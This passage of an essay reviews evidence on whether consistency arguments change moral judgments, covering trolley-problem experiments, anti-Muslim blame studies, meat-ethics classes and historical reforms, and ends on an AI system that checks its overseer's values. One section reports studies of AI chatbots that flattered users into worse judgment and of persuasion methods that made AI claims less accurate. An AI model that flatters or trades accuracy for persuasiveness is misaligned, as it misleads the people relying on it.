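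In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied which case people read first. Those who read Push first rated Switch about half a point worse than those who read Switch first. Kumar and Campbell think the people who read Push first saw no relevant difference between the cases and brought their second judgment into line with their first.

Rehren and Blunden object that half a point is less than a tenth of the scale. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found a larger effect in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, for which they questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. The average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a harsher case (*d* = 0.62). Since 4 means neither good nor bad, the average moved only from mild approval to roughly neutral.

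The order of the cases swayed philosophers as easily as everyone else, including specialists in ethics, those who claimed expertise on these very dilemmas, and those who said their opinions had been stable beforehand. Even if Kumar and Campbell have explained the effect correctly, it is awkward for them, because the order of two questions is no reason to judge either case differently. Someone who adjusts their view of Switch to match their view of Push has become more consistent, but might have kept a different view of Switch had they read Switch first. Later experiments found the same pattern when people decided invented legal cases, both alone and in groups.

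Another explanation is that people treat their reaction to the first case as evidence about a general rule. Someone appalled by Push loses confidence that one should always save the most lives, and then judges Switch more harshly. It is also possible that Push draws attention to the chain of events leading from the act to the victim's death, and people then notice the same chain in Switch. The first explanation still involves moral reasoning, though from a principle instead of a direct comparison of the cases, while the second requires no reasoning about consistency.

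In a further test in the 2015 experiment, half of the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller. Of this group, 39% gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. Thinking longer seems to have helped people find or invent a difference between the cases, much as Thornwell did when abolitionists quoted the Golden Rule at him.

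### Asking people to think harder

Many experimenters have tried to make people reflect more, or less, before they judge a moral dilemma. Some set a time limit or have people memorise something while they decide, and others prompt them to rely on reason. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 results from experiments with a total of 14,003 participants to test whether reflection makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The average effect was in that direction but not statistically significant.

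One well-known experiment found that people favoured the sacrifice more after working through a few tricky arithmetic problems meant to make them more reflective. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* lists two attempts to repeat it, both of which failed. By contrast, the more recent *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences.

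These experiments gave people time or encouragement to think, but no arguments. A philosophy course also provides arguments. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) followed 137 Princeton students through a semester of moral philosophy and compared them with 62 students who did not take the course. The readings included Singer's argument about the drowning child. On twelve issues, from the death penalty to reparations for slavery, the philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale than the other students' did. The philosophy students were also more likely to switch sides.

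Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views the most. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence but did not predict a change of view. This fits the idea that argument plays a modest role by making people doubt a gut feeling without necessarily leading them to a particular conclusion. But the students had chosen their own courses. Oktar and colleagues also measured how far views moved regardless of direction, so a student who came to accept the death penalty counted the same as one who came to reject it.

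### Blaming one group and not another

*Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims* (Bruneau, Kteily and Falk, 2018) came much closer to testing internal critique. Many Americans blame Muslims in general for terrorist attacks by a few Muslims, but do not blame white people or Christians in general for attacks by white or Christian extremists. The researchers first tested eight short videos that might reduce such blame. The most effective was an interview with a Muslim American woman who pointed out that nobody blames all Christians for the Ku Klux Klan.

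They then repeated the test with 582 Americans. People who watched the interview put Muslims' responsibility for the Paris attacks of November 2015 at 20 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people who watched nothing. A third group, who watched a video that held Muslims collectively responsible, averaged about 40. The two videos had equally large effects in opposite directions (*d* = 0.31 for each).

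The woman in the interview may have been persuasive because she was likeable, so the team designed an exercise without her. Participants read about three mass killings by white men, such as Dylann Roof's murder of nine Black churchgoers in Charleston. They rated their own responsibility for the killings and that of white Americans. They then rated the responsibility of individual Muslims, including a bank teller in Jordan called Ahmad, for another attack. Finally, they rated how responsible Muslims in general were for the Paris attacks. Their average rating was 17.8, half the 35.5 given by people who had not done the exercise (*d* = 0.47). They were also somewhat less likely to sign petitions against Muslims, but their general feelings towards Muslims were not significantly warmer.

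The same experiment tested two other explanations of moral reform. To test new facts, the researchers asked one group to guess what share of recent European terrorist attacks Muslims had carried out. The average guess was 39%, and the researchers then told the group that the true figure was under 2%. To test guilt, they told other groups that most Americans had opposed taking in Jewish refugees around the time of the Second World War. Neither exercise reduced collective blame, which favours the consistency explanation. Historians can never compare causes this directly. But the comparison was not quite even, because only the hypocrisy exercise had people practise answering questions about collective blame just before the question that measured it.

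After the exercise, people still blamed Muslims in general nearly twice as much as they had blamed white Americans (17.8 against 9.7), so they had reduced the inconsistency but not removed it. They could also have become consistent by blaming white Americans more, but those questions came first, and participants had already committed to low numbers by the time they reached the last question. None of the conditions in this experiment reversed the order, although the trolley studies suggest that doing so might have mattered.

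Bruneau and two colleagues later ran a similar exercise with several hundred white Spaniards and surveyed them again after a month and after a year. *A simple intervention enduringly reduces anti-Muslim sentiment* (Berger, 2019), a University of Pennsylvania press release, says that the difference in blame between those who did the exercise and those who didn't held steady for the whole year. Reynolds (2019), in *Simple “hypocrisy intervention” reduces collective blaming of Muslims for extremism*, is more cautious about how long the effect lasted. Those who did the exercise initially gave an average blame rating of 16, compared with 44 for the others. They still blamed Muslims significantly less after a month, but after a year there was only a trend in that direction, which could be due to chance. Islamist terrorists carried out a large attack in Spain between the first two surveys, and those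 who had done the exercise also blamed Muslims less for that attack.

The Spanish experiment provides some of the long-term evidence that Rehren and Blunden found missing, and it suggests that the effect of a one-minute exercise can last at least a month. The effect was strongest in people who said they value being consistent, as we would expect if inconsistency was what bothered them.

*Partisan Animosity as Blame* suggests that the exercise may instead have reminded people that they had no standing to blame anyone. A man who has lied to his wife may stop calling his brother a liar but still think he is one. If so, people expressed less blame without changing their minds about who deserved it. Their greater reluctance to sign petitions fits either explanation.

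### A counterexample to a principle

The psychologists Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel tested whether a single case could weaken people's belief in a principle. Most of their participants agreed strongly that in matters of life and death one should do whatever saves the most people. They then read a dilemma in which almost everyone rejects that choice. A standard example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. Afterwards the participants agreed less with the principle, and they still did several hours later.

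This is a very pure form of internal critique, since only the person's own reaction to a case counted against the principle. The principle was also easy to revise. Few people have organised their lives around saving the greatest number, and nobody expected the participants to act on the principle right away. A slaveholder who met a counterexample to "the Bible permits slavery" had much more reason to look for a way to avoid revising his belief.

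It is less clear whether changing their minds about cases also leads people to change their general principles. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers saw the dilemmas affected whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than causing the death as a side effect. In 2015, they found no such effect on philosophers.

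### Conversations at the front door

Political campaigns have tested moral persuasion outside the laboratory. An early study, published in *Science* in 2014, claimed that one conversation with a gay canvasser could persuade voters to support same-sex marriage for months. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who wanted to run a similar study, noticed that the data looked wrong, and the journal retracted the paper.

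Their own experiment appeared in 2016. In Miami, 56 canvassers talked to voters for about ten minutes, either about transgender people or, in the comparison group, about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to remember a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people had similar experiences. Of the 501 voters who came to the door, those who had this conversation felt about ten points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale than the comparison group did, and the difference lasted at least three months. They were also more likely to support a law against discrimination, even after watching an advertisement that attacked it.

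Later experiments cast doubt on reading the canvassers' request as a consistency argument, though it looks a little like one because it invites voters to treat someone else's case like their own. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more trials with 6,869 voters. In one, some canvassers gave arguments for including unauthorised immigrants, while others gave the same arguments and also exchanged stories with the voter without judging what they heard. The arguments had no detectable effect on their own, but combined with stories they had a small one (*d* = 0.08) that lasted at least four months.

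Kalla and Broockman then tried to separate the effects of different kinds of story. Hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group reduced prejudice. Asking voters to recall a similar experience of their own seemed to add nothing, even though this step would have let them notice an inconsistency. Expanded sympathy explains this pattern better than internal critique does. However, the arguments that failed were campaigners' usual points about immigration. Unlike the participants in Bruneau's exercise, these voters were not shown that two of their own judgments conflicted.

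### Arguments for giving money away

Charity experiments can measure what people do with money, which is harder to fake than an opinion. A few years after their work on order effects, the same two researchers held a contest for the argument that would persuade the most people to donate. Readers had a chance of winning a $10 bonus and could promise part of it to charity. Those who read the winning argument, by the philosophers Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer, promised about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 for people who read something unrelated.

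Singer and Lindauer's argument appealed to consistency. For $25, a charity can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind with trachoma, an eye infection. Most parents would pay $25,000 or more, if they had it, to save their own child's sight. Someone who refuses to give the $25 is therefore treating the other child as less than a thousandth as important as their own, and few people are willing to say that. But the text also told readers that blindness is cheap to prevent, which many of them probably did not know. We can't tell from the contest how much of the extra $1.40 was due to the comparison rather than to this new fact.

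Lindauer, Singer and four colleagues also compared a philosophical argument with an emotional appeal that used a picture of a single child in need. Both raised donations, with no significant difference between them, and combining them was not clearly better than using one. The team was surprised that the argument did as well as an appeal they considered well tested. Since then, researchers have failed to replicate the best-known experiment supporting such appeals. When they corrected for journals' preference for positive results, the advantage of describing one victim instead of many shrank to almost nothing. Matching the emotional appeal may therefore be less impressive than it first seemed.

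### Arguments made by AI systems

Experiments on persuasion have become much larger because AI systems can hold thousands of conversations at once. In a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, moved people about 10 points on a 100-point scale towards the side it argued for. After a month, roughly 40% of the effect remained. The methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

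An earlier experiment shows that the same method can easily move people in either direction. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and two colleagues gave 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT about trolley problems. ChatGPT had given answers both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. People tended to follow whichever advice they got, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice.

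AI systems can also make people's moral judgment worse without arguing for anything. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. When the chatbot flattered them, they became surer they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better. A system that pointed out their double standards might have had the opposite effect, but people might also have stopped using it.

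None of these studies tested consistency arguments separately from the other things an AI system may say. They also used models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the effects could now be larger.

### Cost, opposition and scale

The randomised experiments are good evidence that arguments can change moral judgments, but participants had almost nothing to lose by changing theirs. An American who moves a slider from 35 to 18 gives up no income and offends no neighbours, and the most anyone could lose in the donation contest was $10. Patrick Henry would have lost far more by freeing his slaves. Ethics committees would not approve an experiment with stakes that high, and researchers could not afford to run one.

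It is also hard to know how much small effects would add up to over time. Suppose an argument moves someone 10 points and 40% of that remains a month later, as in the British study. If the person hears a new argument every month and 60% of the accumulated change fades each time, the total never exceeds about 17 points. If instead the 4 points left from each argument after a month are permanent, the person will have moved more than 40 points within a year, which is closer to the scale of a moral reform. Two surveys a month apart can't distinguish between these cases.

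Outside an experiment, an argument's opponents can also answer it or stop people from hearing it. In 1835 a crowd in Charleston broke into the post office and burned abolitionist pamphlets. Bruneau's participants were paid for their attention, and no one was there to suggest a relevant difference between Dylann Roof and the Paris attackers.

Experiments on separate individuals may miss much of an argument's effect, because they don't count the friends and relatives whom a convert later influences. Measuring that influence requires randomly assigning whole communities. Elizabeth Levy Paluck and two colleagues did this with 56 New Jersey middle schools, and in some of them encouraged small groups of students to take a public stand against bullying and other conflict. Disciplinary reports of conflict fell by about 30% compared with the other schools, and the effect was larger where classmates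 already looked up to more of the chosen students.

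## Animals: a test on an unfinished case

Giving up meat is a bigger sacrifice than moving a slider in an experiment but a far smaller one than freeing one's slaves, and researchers can use food receipts to check whether people do it. The usual argument against factory farming is also a simple consistency argument, and many people already accept its premises. *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports that most people in several developed countries now have ethical concerns about factory farms, yet nearly everyone there eats meat.

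Most people still think eating meat is acceptable, so it is not a recognised moral error, and it may not be an error at all. Without settling that question, researchers can test whether an argument from premises people hold changes what they believe and buy.

### Singer's argument and the usual replies

Peter Singer's argument in *Animal Liberation* (1975) can be set out in five steps:

1. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, so any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
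2. Equal interests deserve equal consideration. A being's species, like a person's race or sex, is not in itself a reason to give its suffering less weight.
3. Pigs, cows and chickens can suffer, and factory farms make them suffer severely.
4. Most people in rich countries can eat well without factory-farmed meat, so they would lose mainly a pleasure by giving it up.
5. People who buy this meat pay farmers to go on producing it.

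Singer concludes that they should stop buying it.

The claim about equal consideration is the most disputed. Jeremy Bentham made a similar point in 1789, when he wrote that the question to ask about animals was "Can they suffer?" Singer defends the claim by asking what difference between humans and animals could justify ignoring an animal's pain. If a critic names reason or language, Singer answers that newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities lack these too, and that hardly anyone would be willing to farm them. A critic could resolve the inconsistency by valuing disabled people less, which is one reason many disability-rights advocates dislike the comparison.

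Carl Cohen, a philosopher who defended animal experiments, replied that babies and disabled people belong to a kind whose typical members can reason. Singer and his supporters answer that we should treat individuals according to their own characteristics, just as we would not turn a strong woman away from a job because women are weaker on average. Bernard Williams thought that loyalty to fellow humans needs no further justification, though a racist could say the same about loyalty to a race. Peter Carruthers thinks morality is the set of rules that rational agents would agree on. Animals can't take part in such an agreement, and Carruthers argues that the agents would still protect every human being, because drawing a line between some humans and others would be dangerous.

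Other critics accept that the animals' suffering matters but say that one shopper makes no difference to it. Suppose a supermarket cuts its order by 1,000 chickens each time sales fall by 1,000. A customer who buys one fewer chicken has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the cut, so on average she still spares one chicken. The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that waste and spare stock along the supply chain may make her chance much lower.

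James Rachels's "basic argument for vegetarianism" avoids the dispute about equality. Rachels says that causing great suffering requires a good reason, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough one. Someone who thinks a pig's pain matters a tenth as much as a person's can accept this argument, so it comes closer to a pure internal critique than Singer's version does.

### What students bought after a class

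*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a test of whether such arguments affect behaviour, conducted in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half of the courses' discussion groups read Rachels's article and discussed it for 50 minutes, and the rest did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who read Rachels's article to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

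The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat, both among students who would go on to discuss meat and among the others. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. The effect seemed to last at least several weeks. It came from many students buying meat somewhat less often, and only one appears to have become a vegetarian.

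Students' opinions also changed. In the meat groups, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. But the correlation between students' opinions and their meat purchases was only 0.13, which means that opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. This trial has the data on individuals that Rehren and Blunden found missing for past reforms, and the link between changed belief and changed behaviour still looks weak.

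The class may also have worked through something other than argument. Vegetarians led all the meat discussions, and some told their students they were vegetarian. An optional film included footage from factory farms, and a third of the meat groups watched all of it. In Scientific American, Schwitzgebel said he suspected that social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a bigger part.

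In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same researchers used discussion leaders with varied diets and showed the film to only half of the groups. The share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54% whether or not they had seen the film, so the film did not cause the change in opinion. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, possibly with a bigger drop among those who saw the film. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students and compared them with 226 who were not taking the courses, which is a weaker design than a randomised trial. The pandemic prevented them from following the students for a year.

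Two other results from the original trial are less encouraging. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that advertised its vegan dishes. Only 10% of those who used it chose a meal without meat, and the figure was the same in both sets of groups. The students who had read Singer on charity were slightly less willing than the others to give up expensive luxuries. The argument may have annoyed them or made them realise how much they would have to give up.

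### A lecture with effects three years later

The longest study, *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023), randomly assigned economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles to a talk about meat or one on another subject. The talk on meat spent about 25 minutes on climate change and 20 on health, and made no argument about animals. It also gave students a list of plant-based meals in the dining halls and encouraged them to eat less meat.

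The researchers then tracked 213 students through more than 100,000 meals. Students who had heard the talk were 4.6 percentage points less likely than the others to choose meat in the first year, 6.4 points in the second and 9.7 in the third. Part of this apparent growth came from students graduating and leaving the sample. Among those who stayed all three years, the effect was already 7.5 points in the first year.

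Such a lasting effect from one lecture is surprising, and the study involved only ten classes, so an unusual group of friends in one or two of them could have strongly influenced the result. The students who heard the talk were also eating somewhat less meat beforehand, although the analysis compares each student with their own earlier habits. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe the effect as fading almost completely by the end of the first year, while The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* says it weakened but was still statistically significant over the whole academic year.

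If the effect is real, new facts and self-interest may explain it better than internal critique. Students heard in the talk that they could protect their own health by eating less meat, and someone with no concern for animals could have acted on that.

### An unsolved problem

Two reviews of the wider research reached very different conclusions, although the statistician Maya Mathur worked on both. The 2021 review combined 100 studies of appeals that mentioned or showed farm animals. On average, people who received an appeal were 22% more likely to eat, buy or plan to eat little meat. If 50 out of 100 people would have done so anyway, an appeal would raise the number to 61. But most of the studies were short, and most relied on what people said about their diets or intentions. Someone who has just watched a film about slaughterhouses may promise to eat less meat and then forget.

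Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, were much stricter. They included only randomised trials that had a minimum number of participants and measured consumption at least a day after the appeal or other intervention began. This left 41 studies with about 87,000 people. The average effect was a *d* of 0.07, and only 0.03 for appeals to animal welfare. After a correction for journals' preference for positive results, the overall effect was close to zero. Adding studies that narrowly missed the review's standards raised the overall effect to 0.2, which suggests that much of the earlier optimism came from weaker methods.

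Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praises their review's open data but says it excluded small studies unnecessarily and relied too often on guesses when converting results to a common scale. These faults could have shifted the estimate, but they don't make the self-reports in the earlier review any more reliable.

The Riverside results are less exceptional than they look beside these averages. A purchase either contains meat or doesn't, and when about half do, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a fall of six or seven percentage points is a *d* of only about 0.13. A long discussion with a teacher may also work better than a leaflet. The researchers chose meat partly because they thought Californian students' opinions about it would be easy to change.

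Studies that tried to reduce only red and processed meat had a larger average effect (0.25). But people may have replaced beef with chicken, and it takes more than a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. Someone who made this change to help the climate could easily cause more animals to suffer.

The effect of a pledge may not last either. In *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, French students who pledged to eat less meat cut down more than a comparison group during the month. Three months later, both groups were eating less meat than at the start, but the reduction was the same in each.

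### Ethics professors at dinner

If argument changes behaviour slowly, people who study moral arguments for a living should show the effect most clearly. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, asked American professors what they thought of regularly eating the meat of mammals and how often they ate it.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
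|---|---|---|---|
| Called it morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Ate it at this many meals a week, on average | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but the two groups differed much less in what they ate. Of the ethicists who called eating mammals bad, 27% had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal. Like Patrick Henry, who condemned slavery but kept slaves, these ethicists did what they condemned, though they had much less to lose by changing.

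Some of the professors also seem to have underestimated how much meat they ate. Of those who said they ate mammals at one meal a week, 21% had done so the evening before, compared with an expected 14% at most.

Ethicists did no better on most other questions. Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude from their studies in *The Behavior of Ethicists* that ethicists behave, on average, like other professors. Vegetarianism may be a partial exception. Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey in German-speaking countries for *The moral behavior of ethics professors* and found that ethicists judged meat-eating more harshly and reported eating less meat. That could be an effect of the arguments, but people who already care about animals may also be more likely to become ethicists.

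### How people keep both their concern and their meat

Psychologists have studied how people live with the "meat paradox", the combination of caring about animals and liking to eat them. One way is to avoid thinking of meat as an animal. Shops sell it in pieces that look nothing like a pig or a cow. Mathur and colleagues describe experiments in which people became less willing to eat a meat dish after seeing it beside a photograph of the animal. People also avoid learning about farms, and some admit this to researchers.

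Another way is to think less of the animal. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to eat beef or nuts. Afterwards, those who had eaten beef attributed less capacity for suffering to cows than those who had eaten nuts. Because the assignment was random, the difference in belief can't have come first. If a single snack can have this effect, a lifetime of eating meat might make people much less receptive to Singer's argument, and their lower view of cows would seem to them like an ordinary opinion.

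People also justify eating meat as natural, normal, necessary and nice, and Pleasants describes similar beliefs about slavery. The resemblance suggests that such beliefs are poor evidence that a practice is acceptable. It doesn't prove that the two practices are equally wrong, since people could justify sleeping in the same way. Jalil and colleagues challenged two of these justifications in their lecture, telling students that meat was unnecessary for good health and harmful to the climate.

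Pets make the inconsistency especially clear. Many people would report a neighbour for keeping a dog in a crate all its life but buy bacon from pigs kept that way. Advocates have used this comparison in leaflets for years. Animal-welfare appeals have a small effect on average, which suggests that most readers either see a difference between dogs and pigs or accept the point without changing what they eat.

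### Laws, company pledges and substitutes

Meat consumption has grown since Singer's book appeared. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the world produced about 70 million tonnes of meat in 1961 and more than 350 million tonnes a year in the early 2020s. Production per person roughly doubled. Much of the increase came from rising incomes in countries such as China, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to the argument. Gallup's surveys of Americans are more relevant. In 1999, 6% called themselves vegetarian, and in 2023, 4% did.

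Laws on how farmers keep animals have changed more. Britain banned veal crates in 1990, and in 1999 it banned sow stalls, in which a pregnant pig can't turn round. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens from 2012. In 2018, 63% of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very cramped housing, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023.

Most people who voted for the Californian law presumably went on eating meat. Like Brown's imagined petitioners in Nottingham, hardly any of them owned a business it restricted, and they would have to pay only slightly more for eggs and bacon. Voters have been less willing to support more expensive reforms. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming after its opponents warned of higher prices.

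Anthis and Anthis, who studied British antislavery to advise campaigners against animal farming, recommend focusing more on institutions than on individual shoppers. The evidence on consumer appeals supports that advice. Campaigners need to persuade far fewer people to get a law or company policy adopted, and the change also affects what everyone else buys.

From about 2015, campaigners used this approach to persuade or pressure hundreds of food companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. McDonald's made the promise for its American restaurants in 2015 and kept it about two years early. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from fewer than one in six in 2016 to about two in five in 2024. The campaigners argued with executives in private, but they also threatened companies with protests and bad publicity. This was contention by the animals' allies, and executives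 could give in to it without believing that hens matter.

Good substitutes could change people's interests without any argument, much as factory yarn may have removed a reason to bind girls' feet. *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)* reports a trial of 115 British adults, half of whom received free meat substitutes for four weeks, along with recipes and information. Participants ate about 130 grams of meat a day at the start. After four weeks, the recipients were eating 63 grams a day less than the comparison group, and four weeks after the free food ended the difference was still 39 grams. This effect is far larger than that of most appeals, but the participants had volunteered and kept their own food diaries.

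Plant-based products still make up only about 1% of retail meat sales in the United States. Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, remains rare and expensive. Florida banned its sale in 2024, with the support of cattle ranchers. If substitutes become cheaper and better than meat, people may find it much easier to agree with Singer, and historians will have trouble telling whether his argument or the price did more to change people's minds.

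### Protection for those who cannot protest

Elizabeth Anderson holds that the powerful rarely correct their moral errors until the people they wrong resist. Animals can't organise resistance, and small children hardly can, yet both have gained legal protection, so resistance by the victims is not always necessary for reform. In 1822 Britain made it a crime to treat horses, cattle and sheep cruelly, and in 1833 it limited children's work in textile mills.

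Sympathy seems to have contributed to the law of 1822, and it spread from one cause to another. The abolitionists William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton helped found the first animal protection society in 1824. But the law mainly affected carters and cattle drovers, who had no vote. When Parliament debated an earlier bill in 1809, the politician William Windham objected that members who hunted for pleasure should not punish poor men for cruelty. This was also a consistency argument, but he used it against the reform. Parliament later protected cart horses but did not restrict fox-hunting until 2004.

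Farm animals today are in a similar position. Many American states have strict animal cruelty laws but exempt common farming practices, regardless of what those practices do to the animals. The law has protected animals most where few influential people gain from harming them.

Consistency arguments did more for children. In 1830 Richard Oastler, a land agent in Yorkshire, wrote to a Leeds newspaper asking why people who petitioned against colonial slavery ignored the children who worked thirteen hours a day in Bradford's mills. His letter helped start a mass campaign. However, many adult mill workers joined it because they hoped a limit on children's hours would shorten their own, and many landowners were glad to see Parliament restrict the manufacturers. Children therefore had allies with their own reasons to support the campaign and far more power to protest than the children had. Unlike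 animals, children also grow up, and every voter was once a child.

Anderson could reply that these cases partly support her, since the victims who could not resist got only as much protection as others were willing to give them. People can also learn what victims want from their resistance, but there are other ways to find out. Researchers have measured how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest before she lays an egg, and such work contributed to the scientific advice behind Europe's ban on the barest cages. European law still allows hens to be caged, but it now requires every cage to contain a nest.

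## What the record implies for correcting an AI overseer's values

Researchers can measure how badly a hen wants a nest by how heavy a door she will push open to reach it, but they can't measure how much her wants should count against the price of eggs. Whenever the overseers of an AI system mark a moral judgment as good or bad, they too are answering a question that measurement can't settle, and they may all be making the same mistake.

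Errors in mathematics are easier to expose. Suppose an overseer is sure that a conjecture is true, and an AI system finds a counterexample. The system can write out its argument in a formal language, and a proof checker will test each step against fixed rules, whatever the overseer believes. The overseer still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what he meant, but once he has, he must give up the conjecture.

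A logic solver can check whether two moral duties conflict, but it can't determine which should give way. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) extracted 185 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels and used a solver to check that the two duties in each conflicted. In 156 of them, a person could fulfil either duty but not both.

The same goes for slavery. Nobody can consistently believe that it is wrong to hold an innocent person in bondage, that the slaves of South Carolina are innocent people, and that planters may hold them in bondage. A solver would find the contradiction, but dropping any one of the three beliefs removes it. Abolitionists dropped the third, and Thornwell in effect dropped the first.

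### A check built from the overseer's own judgments

An AI system could still look for such conflicts and put them to its overseer. The check might work like this:

1. The system asks the overseer to judge several hundred cases and to state the principles he accepts.
2. It searches his answers for judgments that conflict.
3. For each conflict, it makes the best case for changing one judgment and the best case for changing the other. It also suggests any difference between the cases that would let him keep both.
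4. The overseer revises a judgment or adopts a difference, and gives his reasons.
5. The system tries his answer on new cases and goes back to step 2 if it finds another conflict.

This is the consistency reasoning that Kumar and Campbell describe, except that a machine does the searching. It requires no ground truth, and the overseer never has to rely on the system's judgment about what is right.

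The search is hard because the same person often answers the same moral question differently at different times. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The 404 people they studied each completed at least three sessions, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

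Suppose an overseer regards two cases as alike but gives an atypical answer to each 10% of the time. His answers will clash on about 18% of such pairs, even though his usual answers agree. The system would therefore have to ask about each case more than once before reporting a conflict.

A change of answer is also hard to interpret. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell these apart from choices alone, which is why the overseer has to give reasons in step 4. But people can invent reasons, as some participants in the trolley experiments may have done when experimenters told them to reflect.

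### An overseer in South Carolina in 1850

Suppose such a system existed in 1850, and the overseer who judged its answers was a planter in South Carolina. He owned a hundred people and sincerely accepted the Bible and the Constitution.

In step 1, much depends on who writes the cases. If the planter's friends write them, they will ask how much food a master owes his slaves, and probably not whether a slave may leave. But suppose the list is a fair one. The system could then find conflicts like these:

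| Judgments the planter accepts | A revision that helps the enslaved | A revision that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may part a couple whom God has joined, but an owner may sell a slave's wife | Recognise slave marriages in law | Say that a sale ends a marriage, as death does |
| Christians should read the Bible, but the state may forbid people to teach slaves to read | Repeal the ban | Say that slaves need only hear the Bible read |
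| Bringing slaves from Africa is piracy, but buying them in Virginia is respectable | End the trade between states | Reopen the trade with Africa |
| Black people need masters to look after them, but free black families in Charleston look after themselves | Free the slaves who could do the same | Enslave the free families too |

White Southerners tried or proposed everything in the last column. In 1835 the Savannah River Baptist Association ruled that slaves separated from their spouses by sale could remarry, because it considered the separation equivalent to death. Churches taught slaves a catechism by word of mouth. In 1858 the Alabama politician William Yancey, who wanted to repeal the federal laws against the African slave trade, asked why it was wrong to buy slaves in Africa if it was right to buy them in Virginia. In 1859 Arkansas passed a law requiring free black people to leave the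 state or face enslavement.

Some people also supported the position in the middle column. During the Civil War, a number of Southern ministers called on their states to recognise slave marriages and to let slaves learn to read. They feared that God was punishing the South for denying slaves these things. Their reasoning from scripture led them to a real improvement, but most still believed that slavery itself was lawful.

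The check would therefore be most likely to work on reforms that cost the planter little. For a man with a hundred slaves, the revisions in the last column cost nothing, while some of those in the middle would cost him most of his fortune. Step 3 even helps him defend his position, since a system that argues both sides fairly has to give him Thornwell's reply to the Golden Rule, perhaps in a better form than Thornwell managed. The check might also work on someone still undecided, as Frederick Douglass was about the Constitution.

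Even if the planter became convinced that slavery was wrong, he could not free his slaves on his own, because South Carolina had required the legislature's approval since 1820.

In the worst outcome, the planter resolves his conflicts during the check but still believes in slavery. Having thought about the question harder than most of his neighbours, he could reasonably feel surer of his view. The system would learn from his corrected answers, which would contain fewer contradictions for a later critic to find.

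### Which causes of reform a system could supply

Nobody has tested how far an AI system could substitute for the causes of past reforms, so the claims below are inferences from the historical cases.

Finding inconsistencies is the easiest part. Past critics had to guess which of their readers' beliefs conflicted, and most published one argument for everybody. An AI system could compare thousands of one person's judgments and privately raise the conflict that bothered him most. Elizabeth Anderson warns that people resist the facts when they hear a complaint as an attack on their group, so a planter might admit more to a machine than to a Boston abolitionist.

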